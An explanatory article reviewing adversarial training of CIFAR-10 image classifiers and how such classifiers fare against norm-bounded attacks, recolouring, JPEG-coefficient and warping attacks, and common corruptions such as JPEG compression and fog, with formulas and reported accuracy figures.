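# How adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers hold up against JPEG, recolouring and other attacks they were not trained on

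## Background: adversarial training and the norm bound on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs used to train and compare image classifiers. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels and shows an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Each pixel has three colour values, so a picture consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. They train on 50,000 of the pictures and test on the other 10,000. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best accuracy of 99.5% on unaltered test images, which leaves little room for improvement on plain recognition.

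An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the same object. The attacker can use the network's own gradients to work out which way to change each colour value. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, includes one ordinary network at the bottom of its CIFAR-10 table for comparison. That network labels 94.78% of the clean test images correctly but 0.0% of the attacked ones, even though the attack changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

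The most successful defence so far is adversarial training. At each training step, an attack perturbs the inputs to raise the classifier's loss as much as it can within a set bound, and the classifier is trained on the perturbed inputs. The bound usually limits a norm, a single number that measures the size of the change. Real attackers don't have to stay within that bound. They can tint a photograph, bend it a little, or disturb the frequency coefficients in which a JPEG file stores it. Since 2017, researchers have been measuring how classifiers trained with a norm bound cope with such changes.

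### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$R(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y), \qquad \text{with } \theta \text{ chosen to minimise the average of } R$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the weights of the network. L is the loss, which is large when the network favours a wrong label. The perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 numbers to add to the image, and S, the threat model, is the set of perturbations the attacker can use. R, the inner maximum, is the largest loss the attacker can cause on an image with a δ from S. Training adjusts θ to make R small on average. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only the zero perturbation.

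Mądry and colleagues favoured this formula because it comes with a guarantee. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no perturbation in S can fool the network on that image, whatever algorithm the attacker runs. Earlier defences mostly targeted particular known attacks and offered no such guarantee. However, the guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, since the loss has many separate peaks as δ varies. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The attack starts from a random δ inside S and repeats one step:

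$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t},\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every number moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then returns the result to the nearest point of S, and a further clip keeps each colour value within its valid range. This version is for attacks that limit the largest single change; other norms need a differently scaled step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use ten steps of 2/255 under a limit of 8/255, which have become the usual CIFAR-10 settings. Without the projection, ten such steps could move a value 20/255 from where it began, exceeding the limit.

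After the last attack step, the trainer updates the weights on the perturbed images and moves to the next batch. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

The guarantee is meaningful only if PGD gets close to the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that their experiments could not exclude an isolated higher peak. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest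 attacks. That estimate has held up fairly well, as the leaderboard's entry for the paper stands at 44.04% under a later, tougher test.

Later recipes still use min-max training. Many replace the plain loss with TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on attacked ones, and add synthetic training images from diffusion models, the technique behind most image generators. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, one architecture's accuracy under attack rose from 63.35% to 67.31% when the synthetic set grew from 1 million to 20 million images, though the larger run also trained for six times as many epochs.

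### Norm balls and their budgets

In principle S could be any set of changes. In most CIFAR-10 work it is a norm ball, meaning all perturbations whose norm is at most some budget ε. Three norms are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ attacker may alter all 3,072 values in an image as long as none changes by more than ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker can choose between many small changes and a few larger ones. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and under it the attacker can do best by changing a few pixels by a large amount.

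The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.031) in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. In the *RobustBench* paper, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took both for their leaderboards from earlier literature, where the budgets were meant to be small enough that no allowed change would alter the true label. They set up no leaderboard for L1, and researchers who test it choose their own budget.

Perturbation sizes cannot be compared directly across norms. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by only about 2.3/255 if it is spread evenly over the image, but it changes a single value by half the full range if it is concentrated there.

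The norm bound is popular largely because it is convenient. A single inequality defines the whole threat model, so two laboratories can be sure they are testing the same thing. Projection also takes little computation, which matters because training requires it after every attack step on every image. For L∞, projection clips each entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and for L2 it shrinks δ to length ε if it is too long. L1 projection takes a little more arithmetic but still has an exact solution.

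Mądry and colleagues also wanted S to capture perceptual similarity, and the L∞ ball was already in use as a natural stand-in for it. They did not claim that the ball captured similarity completely, and they named better measures as an important direction for future research.

### White-box evaluation, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators run actual attacks and report the share of images still labelled correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack may cause more errors. A weak or badly tuned attack therefore makes a poor defence look good.

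Croce and colleagues try to limit this problem in several ways. Their evaluation is white-box, which means that the attacker knows the model completely, weights included. And they use a fixed battery called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by hand and runs four attacks in sequence:

- PGD with automatically adjusted step sizes, raising the usual cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss based on the margin between the network's output scores, which does not change when a network merely scales all its scores up or down;
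- a targeted version of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which queries the network for its outputs and uses no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks, so an image counts as an error if any of the four succeeds.

RobustBench also excludes networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features often hinder the standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Where AutoAttack may still overestimate robustness, the maintainers invite adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. These can lower scores considerably. One entry built on neural differential equations scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once the evaluators add perturbations transferred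 from the model it was based on.

The same correction determines which network ranks first on the L∞ leaderboard. In April 2026 it was one by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained on 300 million synthetic images, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. MeanSparse, a modified version of that network, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an adaptive attack, so it ranks second. Bunzel sorts by the raw AutoAttack score and names MeanSparse the most robust model, which is hard to defend given the adaptive-attack result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first.

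However, the leaderboard includes no CIFAR-10 L∞ model published after 2024, according to Bunzel's July 2026 count of its 98 entries. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, presented a network in 2025 that reaches 74.97% under AutoAttack and is not listed there. That seems to be the highest figure that no later attack has reduced. Either way, nine years after Mądry and colleagues' paper, the best models still misclassify about a quarter of the test images under changes of at most 8/255.

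The robust models are also less accurate than ordinary networks on clean images, by 7.59 percentage points on average. Bunzel calculated this average from the 96 of 98 leaderboard models that had an ordinary counterpart with the same or a similar architecture.

### What the bound leaves out

A norm measures the difference between two images number by number, which is not how people compare them. Few viewers would notice if 10/255 were added to every colour value in a photograph, yet the brightened image lies outside the L∞ ball of 8/255, and its L2 distance from the original is about 2.2, more than four times the standard budget. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can change individual values even more where a dark edge meets a light background. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

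The L∞ ball also contains some images that no longer match their original label. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy on AutoAttack's output levels off at around 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the perturbation had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, one image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. Their scaling laws, fitted to many training runs, predict that networks will also level off near 90%. The human study was small, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but it undermines the assumption that 8/255 is always too small to change what an image shows, and it makes 100% the wrong target for L∞ robust accuracy.

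### Three kinds of unseen attack

An unseen attack differs in type or size from the attacks used in training. For classifiers trained against L∞ attacks at 8/255, the unseen attacks in OODRobustBench, a benchmark by Li, Wang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2024), are L∞ at 12/255, L2 at 0.5, and four attacks with no norm bound on the pixel values.

Raising the budget within the same norm is the mildest departure from the training attack. A smaller budget poses no new threat, since training has already covered every perturbation in it. The ball of radius 12/255 contains the whole ball of radius 8/255, so robust accuracy can only fall, at a rate that differs between classifiers. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that robustness is a curve over the budget ε, and that a ranking at one budget can mislead because the curves of two models may cross. When they moved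 away from RobustBench's reference budget in L2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

Changing the norm gives the attacker some perturbations that training did not cover and removes others that it did. L∞ training still gives substantial protection against L2 attacks, but much less than L2 training does. Huang and colleagues list a large L∞-trained network (WideResNet-70-16) with 70.69% robust accuracy at L∞ 8/255 and 69.78% at L2 0.5. Wu and colleagues report that the best entry of the same design on the L2 leaderboard reaches 84.97% at L2 0.5. Progress in one norm also does not always carry over to the other. A redesigned version of the L∞-trained network gains 0.38 points in L∞ but loses 1.07 in L2.

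Some attacks do not use a norm to bound the change in pixel values. OODRobustBench includes ReColor, which recolours the image, StAdv, which warps it, and PPGD and LPA, which limit the change by a learned estimate of how different two images look. Attacks on JPEG coefficients also belong to this group. All of these attacks have budgets, but the budget may limit how far a colour shifts or how far a pixel moves, and no fixed conversion turns such a limit into an L∞ radius. A classifier's score therefore depends heavily on where the tester sets the limit, and a low score may reflect a large budget as much as a weakness in the classifier.

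## How recolouring, JPEG and warping attacks are made, 2017–2019

Recolouring, JPEG and warping attacks mostly keep the gradient search of PGD but change what it adjusts. Instead of adding a separate number to each colour value, the attacker chooses a set of parameters w, and a fixed procedure T builds the attacked image x′ from the original image and w:

$$\max_{w\in W} L(\theta,\,x',\,y) \quad\text{with } x' = T(x,w), \qquad \nabla_w L = \Big(\frac{\partial T}{\partial w}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x'}L$$

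The budget now limits w instead of the pixels. The second formula is the chain rule. Backpropagation through the network gives a gradient for each colour value as before, and the derivative of T converts it into a gradient for w. The attacker can therefore use any image edit whose output varies smoothly with its settings. Other edits need a smooth approximation or a search without gradients.

### An early colour attack without gradients

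In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) search for colour changes that fool the network, without using gradients. They convert the image to HSV: hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (the largest of red, green and blue). They add one random number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, leave value unchanged, and redraw both numbers until the network misclassifies the image, for up to 1,000 trials. The hue may shift by any amount. The saturation shift starts at zero and its range widens with each trial, so smaller saturation changes tend to be tried first. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge such images, this was the first colour-based attack without a norm bound.

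The search has only two parameters, yet it cut the accuracy of an ordinary VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. Mądry and colleagues' L∞-trained network did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. A VGG16 that Hosseini and Poovendran trained on both clean and randomly colour-shifted pictures was still 69.1% accurate under the attack.

These numbers look very bad for norm-bounded training, but the attack is allowed to make very large colour changes. Hosseini and Poovendran justify this by arguing that people name objects by shape more than by colour, so they still recognise a purple frog as a frog. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, objected that the results include green skies and purple grass, which anyone would notice. Both points are fair. The attack shows that the network depends on colour more than people do, but not that a subtle recolouring would fool it.

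### ReColorAdv

Laidlaw and Feizi designed ReColorAdv to recolour images subtly. It replaces the two global shifts with a flexible function f, which changes each pixel's colour c to f(c). The same f applies throughout the image, so pixels that start with the same colour also end with the same colour. This mostly preserves outlines and shading, so a recolouring can be larger than pixel-by-pixel noise before people notice it.

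The attack stores f on a grid of points in three-dimensional colour space. The attacker picks an output colour at each grid point, and these outputs are the parameters w. For a colour between grid points, f averages the outputs at the eight corners of the surrounding cell, giving nearer corners more weight. This trilinear interpolation is differentiable, so gradients pass through it to the grid. The RGB version has 25 points along each axis, or 15,625 in all.

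On a scale from 0 to 1, a brown with red 0.521, green 0.375 and blue 0.25 lies halfway between two points of the RGB grid, which are 1/24 apart. These points have red values of 0.5 and 0.542 and the same green and blue as the brown. The other corners of the grid cell have no weight, so the brown moves by the average of these two points' shifts. If the attack moves the first point by (+0.10, −0.04, 0) and the second by (+0.08, −0.06, 0), the brown moves by (+0.09, −0.05, 0) and becomes redder. Every pixel of exactly this brown in the image changes by the same amount.

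The gradient flows back along the same path, so if no other pixel falls in a neighbouring cell, each of the two grid points receives half the sum of the gradients at the 300 pixels. The attacker cannot redden the horse's head without also reddening its legs, even if changing only the head would fool the network better.

Two constraints keep the recolouring mild. The first is a hard limit ε on how far each grid point may move along each axis of colour space, and the attack enforces it by clipping after every step. Since interpolation only averages, no colour between the grid points can move further than ε either. The second is a smoothness term in the objective:

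$$\min_f\; L_{\text{adv}}(f,x) + \lambda \sum_{j}\sum_{k\in N(j)} \big\| (f(g_j)-g_j) - (f(g_k)-g_k) \big\|_2, \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

Here g_j is a grid point and N(j) is the set of its neighbours. L_adv is the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong label, or zero once a wrong label leads. The double sum compares each grid point's movement with that of its neighbours, so if green becomes lighter, yellow-green should too. Laidlaw and Feizi found this condition hard to enforce exactly, so they penalise violations and keep only ε as a strict limit.

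The standard version works in CIELUV, a colour space that separates brightness (L) from two colour coordinates (U and V) and in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. In RGB, the attack sometimes left bright green blotches. The attack can change each CIELUV coordinate by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the limit for each RGB channel is 0.1, or about 25/255. For brightness, 0.06 means 6 of 100 units. Laidlaw and Feizi give the limit for U and V as 3 units, but their own scaling formula makes it 12. They also used a coarser grid for brightness (16 points, compared with 32 for U and V) after a finer one had turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

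### ReColorAdv alone and in combination

Laidlaw and Feizi tested the attack on CIFAR-10, mainly with ResNet-32, a small network. They also combined it with an L∞ attack at 8/255 and with StAdv, a warping attack described below. A combined attack applies the edits one after another and optimises all their parameters together. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Clean | ReColorAdv | L∞ | StAdv | ReColorAdv + L∞ | All three |
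|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Trained on L∞ | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Trained on StAdv | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on all three | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| TRADES (L∞) | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |

ReColorAdv alone destroys most of an undefended network's accuracy but is much less effective against a network trained on L∞ attacks. The L∞-trained network has 50.6% accuracy under ReColorAdv, higher than the network trained on ReColorAdv itself. Its accuracy is 74.9% against the RGB version, whose budget is three times as large as the L∞ one, so it can still label many images correctly well outside the L∞ ball. Training on ReColorAdv gives little protection against the L∞ attack, leaving only 5.7% accuracy. Laidlaw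 and Feizi think robustness transfers between these two attacks because both change each pixel in place, whereas StAdv moves content from one pixel to another.

Combining the attacks is far more damaging. The accuracy of TRADES, the best defence in nearly every column, drops from 59.2% under ReColorAdv alone to 22.0% when the attacker adds L∞ noise and to 5.7% with all three attacks. This is partly because the attacker can change each image in more ways.

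Laidlaw and Feizi proved that combining two attacks can produce images that neither can produce alone. For example, if two grey pixels are both at 0.8, an attacker who may darken the whole image by up to 10% can bring both to 0.72. An L∞ attack that may change each pixel by up to 0.03 can then raise the first to 0.75. The L∞ attack alone could not lower the second pixel by 0.08, and darkening alone could not make two equal pixels differ. The combined images need not look worse. Laidlaw and Feizi measured their distance from the originals with LPIPS, which is computed from a neural network's internal activations, and found that adding the second attack raised the distance only slightly and sometimes lowered it.

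They also highlighted the 3.6% accuracy of the network trained on all three attacks, the lowest they knew of after adversarial training. Weak training probably explains part of that result. They started from an ordinary network and trained it for 50 more epochs on batches that were half clean. They ran the attack for 100 iterations in training but 300 in testing, and the same network's accuracy was 8.8% when they tested it with 100. The network had not learned to resist even the plain L∞ attack well, though this was the simplest of its three tasks. Its accuracy against that attack was 7.3%, far below the 30.6% of the network trained on L∞ alone.

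Converting images to greyscale doesn't stop recolouring attacks, because it removes the changes in colour but not those in brightness. An undefended greyscale network's accuracy still fell from 88.3% to 4.1%.

### The JPEG attack

A JPEG file describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, and the JPEG attack perturbs the strengths of those patterns. Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced the attack in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). They drew on a differentiable version of JPEG that Shin and Song built in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017) to fool classifiers that compress their inputs first.

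The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, Cb and Cr. Brightness is a weighted sum, 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B. Shin and Song's encoder, like ordinary JPEG, then averages the two colour channels over 2-by-2 pixel squares, because people see fine detail better in brightness than in colour.

Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 and applies the discrete cosine transform to each block B:

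$$C_{u,v} = \tfrac14\,\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} B_{x,y}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

with α(0) = 1/√2 and α(u) = 1 for all other u. The coefficient C₀,₀ is proportional to the block's average, and larger u and v stand for finer ripples. The transform turns 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients and loses nothing. With the averaged colour channels, a CIFAR-10 image has 16 brightness blocks and 4 blocks in each colour channel. That makes 1,536 coefficients, half as many as its colour values.

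The attacker perturbs these coefficients. Kang and colleagues write the limit as

$$\|\mathrm{JPEG}(x) - \mathrm{JPEG}(x')\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

so every coefficient may change by up to ε. They run PGD on the coefficients instead of the pixels.

After the perturbation comes quantisation, the step at which JPEG discards information. The encoder divides each coefficient by an entry in a fixed table and rounds to the nearest whole number. The entries are large for fine ripples, so the encoder stores those coarsely or not at all. Rounding would stop a gradient attack, because the rounded value stays constant between jumps and its derivative there is zero. Shin and Song replace it with

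$$\lfloor a\rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor a\rceil + (a-\lfloor a\rceil)^3$$

where ⌊a⌉ is a rounded to the nearest whole number. For a = 2.3, true rounding gives 2 with slope 0, and the approximation gives 2.027 with slope 0.27. The error is never more than 0.125.

Decoding reverses the steps. It multiplies by the table entries, applies the inverse transform and converts back to red, green and blue. All of this is linear apart from an added constant, so gradients pass through easily.

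A single block shows what one coefficient does. Start with 64 pixels of the same grey, for which C₁,₁ is zero, and raise its quantised value from 0 to 1. The table entry at quality 50 is 12, so the decoder reads a coefficient of 12 and adds this to the pixel in row x and column y:

$$3\cos\frac{(2x+1)\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)\pi}{16}$$

On the scale from 0 to 255, the top row changes by +2.9, +2.4, +1.6, +0.6, −0.6, −1.6, −2.4 and −2.9. The fourth row changes by at most 0.6, and the lower half repeats the upper half with the signs reversed. All 64 pixels change, each by less than 3. Brightness affects red, green and blue equally, so changing one stored number alters 192 colour values. A colour coefficient affects more pixels, because after averaging its block covers 16 by 16 pixels.

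The same single step has a much larger effect at the highest frequency, C₇,₇. The table entry there is 99, so raising the quantised value by 1 adds a fine checkered pattern that changes pixels by up to 24/255, three times the standard L∞ budget.

For CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues used six JPEG attack budgets (ε) from 0.03125 to 1. These values make sense only as fractions of a quantisation step. If ε = 1 meant a change of 1 in every raw brightness coefficient, pixels would change by about 1/255 of their range on average. That is far too small to explain why even their best adversarially trained network had only 35.4% accuracy at ε = 1.

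*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), by Kang, Sun and colleagues, added versions of the attack that limit either the Euclidean length of the coefficient change or the sum of its absolute values. Under the sum limit, the attack is called L1-JPEG, and the attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few coefficients, leaving strong ripples in one or two blocks instead of faint texture everywhere. The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) include both L∞-JPEG and L1-JPEG.

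### Warping with StAdv

StAdv, by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, moves the picture's content instead of recolouring it. Each pixel i of the attacked image gets a flow vector (Δu, Δv), which points to the place in the original from which the pixel takes its colour. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the attacker optimises 2,048 numbers. The place (u, v) usually falls between pixels, and the attack blends the four nearest ones by bilinear sampling:

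$$x'_i = \sum_{q\in N(u,v)} x_q\,\big(1-|u-u_q|\big)\big(1-|v-v_q|\big)$$

Suppose a dark pixel with value 0.2 has a bright neighbour with value 0.8 on its right. A flow of 0.3 pixels to the right changes the dark pixel's value to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The derivative of the new value with respect to the flow is 0.6, the contrast between the two pixels, and the gradient is passed back to the flow vector through this derivative. In a plain patch of sky, the contrast is near zero and the flow has almost no effect. Consistent with this, Xiao and colleagues found the largest flows near the edges of objects.

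The original StAdv has no hard budget. It minimises an adversarial loss plus τ = 0.05 times a smoothness penalty:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

The sum compares each pixel's flow with its neighbours' flows. It penalises tearing and stretching but not movement itself, so sliding the whole picture sideways would add no penalty. Later researchers limited the size of the flow. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), for example, keeps it inside a ball of radius ε. Experiments in the same paper suggest that "warping" slightly overstates the effect, since the flows mostly shuffled pixels within small regions rather than bending whole shapes, whatever the weight on smoothness.

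Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv as a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the network gives a particular wrong label. It succeeded on 99.56% of attempts against an undefended ResNet-32 and 98.84% against a much larger network. PGD adversarial training at 8/255 cut these rates to 49.19% and 31.6%. A standard optimisation attack limited to 8/255 in L∞ succeeded on 21.4% and 13.9% of attempts against the same two trained networks. StAdv had no hard limit on the flow, so it may have had a larger budget, and it is unclear from these results how much of its advantage comes from warping itself.

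Blurring the attacked pictures with a 3 by 3 average restored about half of the correct labels. When Xiao and colleagues included the blur in the network they attacked, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

They also tested whether people could see the warping. Participants saw an original and its warped copy side by side for two seconds and picked the more realistic one. They chose the warped copy in 47% of trials, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. However, the images were ImageNet-sized photographs, warped to fool an undefended network. A robust network may need stronger warping, and warping is harder to hide in a 32-pixel image.

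### Elastic, and attacks that cover the image

Elastic, Kang and colleagues' version of the same idea, sets an explicit limit on the distortion. The attacker optimises a rough vector field W, with each component at most ε pixels, and smooths it with a Gaussian kernel to get the flow V. Bilinear sampling then works as in StAdv. Because the Gaussian kernel makes the flow smooth, the objective needs no penalty, and PGD can enforce the limit by clipping W.

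Smoothing also means that pixels can move much less than ε. The kernel for 224-pixel images has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, so if the entries of W point in random directions, they nearly cancel, and the flow is only about 9% as strong as W. To move content by the full ε, the attacker has to point W the same way across a whole neighbourhood. Kang and colleagues found the optimisation hard. They used 30 steps for Elastic in training and 10 for the other attacks, and in the first of their two papers they were not confident that 30 was enough. Their CIFAR-10 budgets for Elastic run from 0.125 pixels to 8 pixels, which is a quarter of the image's width.

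Kang and colleagues also built three attacks that partly cover the image. Fog optimises the settings of an algorithm for drawing fog, Snow optimises the brightness and direction of simulated snowflakes, and Gabor adds striped noise and optimises properties such as the stripes' orientation.

### How far the attacked images are from the originals

The table gives rough estimates of the size of these attacks, for comparison with the norm bounds. The estimates use plausible settings for a CIFAR-10 image, and real examples vary a lot around them.

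| Change | L∞ distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ attack using its full budget on every value | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| Hue shifted halfway round the colour wheel | 69/255 | 12 |
| ReColorAdv at 0.06, brightness only | 15/255 | 3.3 |
| JPEG attack at ε = 0.125 | about 25/255 | 1.8 |
| Warping by half a pixel | about 77/255 | 2.2 |

Under the hue shift, a picture filled with the brown from the earlier example turns steel blue. With ReColorAdv, adding six units of brightness to a mid-grey picture raises each of its colour values from about 119 to 134, and changes in U and V would add to that.

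The JPEG figures assume that every brightness coefficient moves by the maximum of one eighth of a quantisation step at quality 50. The typical pixel change is then about 8/255, with peaks about three times as high. Higher quality settings use smaller steps, so quality 75 would halve both values. The estimate also leaves out the final rounding.

Warping changes pixel values most at an edge with a contrast of 0.6, where a half-pixel shift changes the value by 0.3. The L2 figure is based on an assumed typical difference of 0.08 between neighbouring values.

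All of these exceed the usual budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, but milder versions might not. The flows that Xiao and colleagues report for undefended CIFAR-10 networks average 0.0028. If that is a fraction of the image's width, it is about 0.09 pixels. Such a warp would change a strong edge by about 14/255, which exceeds the L∞ budget, but its L2 size would be roughly 0.4, which is within the L2 budget.

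In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) generated L∞, L2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv examples on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR-10. They found that the examples' L∞ and L2 distances from the original images varied widely between attack types.

Enlarging the norm ball until it contains all these images isn't practical. The L∞ radius would have to be about 0.3 to include the half-pixel warp. Within that radius, an attacker could turn any image with pixel values between 0.2 and 0.8 into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier could recover the label.

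## Ordinary JPEG compression and colour change without an attacker

"Robust to JPEG" can mean that a classifier still recognises photographs saved as JPEG files, that someone compresses its inputs to remove an attacker's changes, or that it withstands the JPEG attack, which optimises the frequency coefficients. A classifier can have one of these properties without the others. Ordinary compression involves no attacker, since the encoder rounds the coefficients the same way regardless of which classifier receives the file.

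### CIFAR-10-C

The usual test of ordinary image damage is CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, released alongside a larger ImageNet version. It applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur;
- snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
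- changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged copies of the test set. The score is an average, unlike robust accuracy, which depends on the worst case:

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

Here f is the classifier and C is the collection of corruptions. The score is an average over C, so a corruption that causes misclassifications lowers the score only by its share of that average.

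*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) ran this test on a standard Wide-ResNet-28-10, the L∞-trained network that Mądry and colleagues released, and a network trained with random Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities. The overall average covers 15 corruptions, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.

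| Training | JPEG | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.2 | 59.3 | 90.4 | 92.2 | 76.3 |
| Adversarial | 85.4 | 82.8 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 80.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 90.0 | 91.8 | 71.5 | 58.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training makes the network considerably more robust to JPEG compression, though less accurate on clean images. The adversarially trained network labels 87.3% of clean images correctly and loses only about 2 points under compression, while the standard network starts at about 95% and loses about 18. Training with random noise helps with JPEG even more, so the benefit doesn't depend on training against an attacker.

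Fog has the opposite effect. At the mildest severity, the adversarially trained network is 8 points less accurate than the standard one, roughly the same gap as on clean images. At the highest severity, its accuracy is 44.2%, compared with 76.6% for the standard network.

The contrast result is less certain, because the standard network's 92.2% looks unusually high. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured 82.3% for their own standard network in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. The adversarially trained network's 77.0% is only 5 points below that figure, a smaller gap than on clean images.

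Whether adversarial training helps overall also depends on how the results are averaged. Yin and colleagues report an average accuracy of 81% for the adversarially trained network and 77% for the standard one. But they also calculate the mean corruption error, by dividing the error on each corruption by the standard network's error and averaging the ratios. By that measure the adversarially trained network is 8% worse. Its error under changed brightness, for example, is only 13%, but that is more than twice the standard network's 5%.

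### The frequency explanation and its limits

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so both mostly affect high frequencies. Fog and changed contrast mostly alter broad areas of light and dark, which are low frequencies. They argue that adversarial training and noise training both teach a network to ignore fine detail, which makes it depend more on low frequencies.

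They tested this by adding single wave patterns, each with an L2 norm of 4, to 1,000 test images. The standard network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks coped much better with high frequencies and somewhat worse with the lowest. When they instead added random noise restricted to the very lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

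A simple filter also reproduces much of the pattern without any attack. Yin and colleagues trained a network behind a filter that removes high frequencies. This network was more accurate than the standard one on JPEG images (84.1% compared with 80.1%), but less accurate in fog (81.9% compared with 90.0%) and under changed contrast (69.2% compared with 82.3%).

However, one of their experiments shows that frequency is not the whole explanation. They trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies because they carry so much of the content of natural images.

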